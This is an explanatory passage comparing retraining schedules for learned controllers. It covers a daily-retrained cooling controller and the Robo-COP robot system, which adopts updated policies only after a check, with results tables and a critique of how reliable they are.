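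Batch retraining can be frequent and still careful. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day on all the data so far. Before deployment, they tested whether a model's predictions made physical sense, for example by checking how predicted energy use changed when a chiller's target temperature moved by half a degree. The building's own control system also checked each action and could change it. Daily retraining suits a cooling plant because the plant responds slowly and its controller acts only every five minutes.

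### Fixed and adaptive schedules compared

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the only one of these studies that compares a fixed retraining schedule with an adaptive one on robot tasks. Its system, Robo-COP, has two parts that learn. An orchestrator, a general vision-language model, writes short programs that call either scripted movements or a vision-language-action policy, and keeps notes on what has worked. The policy improves by imitating successful pieces of earlier attempts, including attempts that failed overall, so this is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

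Robo-COP uses another language model to decide when it has enough useful data to retrain. The robot then tries the new policy on real work for up to 25 attempts, with the old one as a fallback. Robo-COP adopts the new policy only if the policy performs the skills it was trained for, the overall success rate falls by no more than ten percentage points, and skills from earlier updates still work.

Zhang and colleagues gave each system 100 attempts at each of ten simulated tasks, then froze it and tested it on 50 new arrangements per task.

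| System | Success while learning | Success in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy never updated | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| Updated every 30 attempts, without a check | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| Robo-COP: updated when needed, with a check | 73.2% | 73.8% |

All three systems kept notes, so the differences should come mainly from the policy updates. Robo-COP skipped retraining on three tasks, where it already succeeded at least 80% of the time. On the other seven, it trained 12 candidate policies and rejected five. It rejected its first candidate on four tasks. On three of those four, the system with the fixed schedule, which installed every policy it trained, ended up performing worse than the system that never updated its policy.

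Robo-COP's average advantage is less dependable than it looks, partly because each system learned each task only once. Robo-COP beat the fixed schedule on four tasks, lost on five and tied on one. Its lead over the never-updated policy drops from 9.0 points to 4.0 if one block-sorting task is excluded. On that task, the never-updated system fell from 61% while learning to 6% in the final test. On the four tasks where Robo-COP kept its original policy, it still scored 5.5 points higher than the never-updated system, so the systems' notes and chance can produce a gap of that size without a policy update.

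The comparison also can't show whether the flexible timing or the check before adoption helped, because the fixed schedule had neither. The five rejected candidates suggest that the check matters, and a fixed schedule with the same check might have done as well.

Tests on a physical arm covered three tasks, each with 50 learning attempts and 20 test attempts. Average success was 50.0% with Robo-COP and 38.3% with the frozen policy. The whole difference came from one task, where Robo-COP adopted an update and succeeded in 14 of 20 test attempts, compared with seven for the frozen policy. Both systems scored 40% on the other two tasks, where Robo-COP rejected its candidate update on one and waited on the other. Forcing an update without the check on the task where it had waited lowered success to 20%.

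After every decision to adopt or reject a policy, Robo-COP marks old advice against using the policy, such as "grasp this block with a scripted movement", as unverified, so that the orchestrator tries the policy again. Old advice should also be marked as unverified after a gripper is repaired, because notes from its last weeks on worn pads would steer the robot away from grasps that work again. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and 100 attempts are too few to cause much wear. A test would need thousands of attempts on real pads and four groups of robots, covering fixed and flexible timing, each with and without a check.
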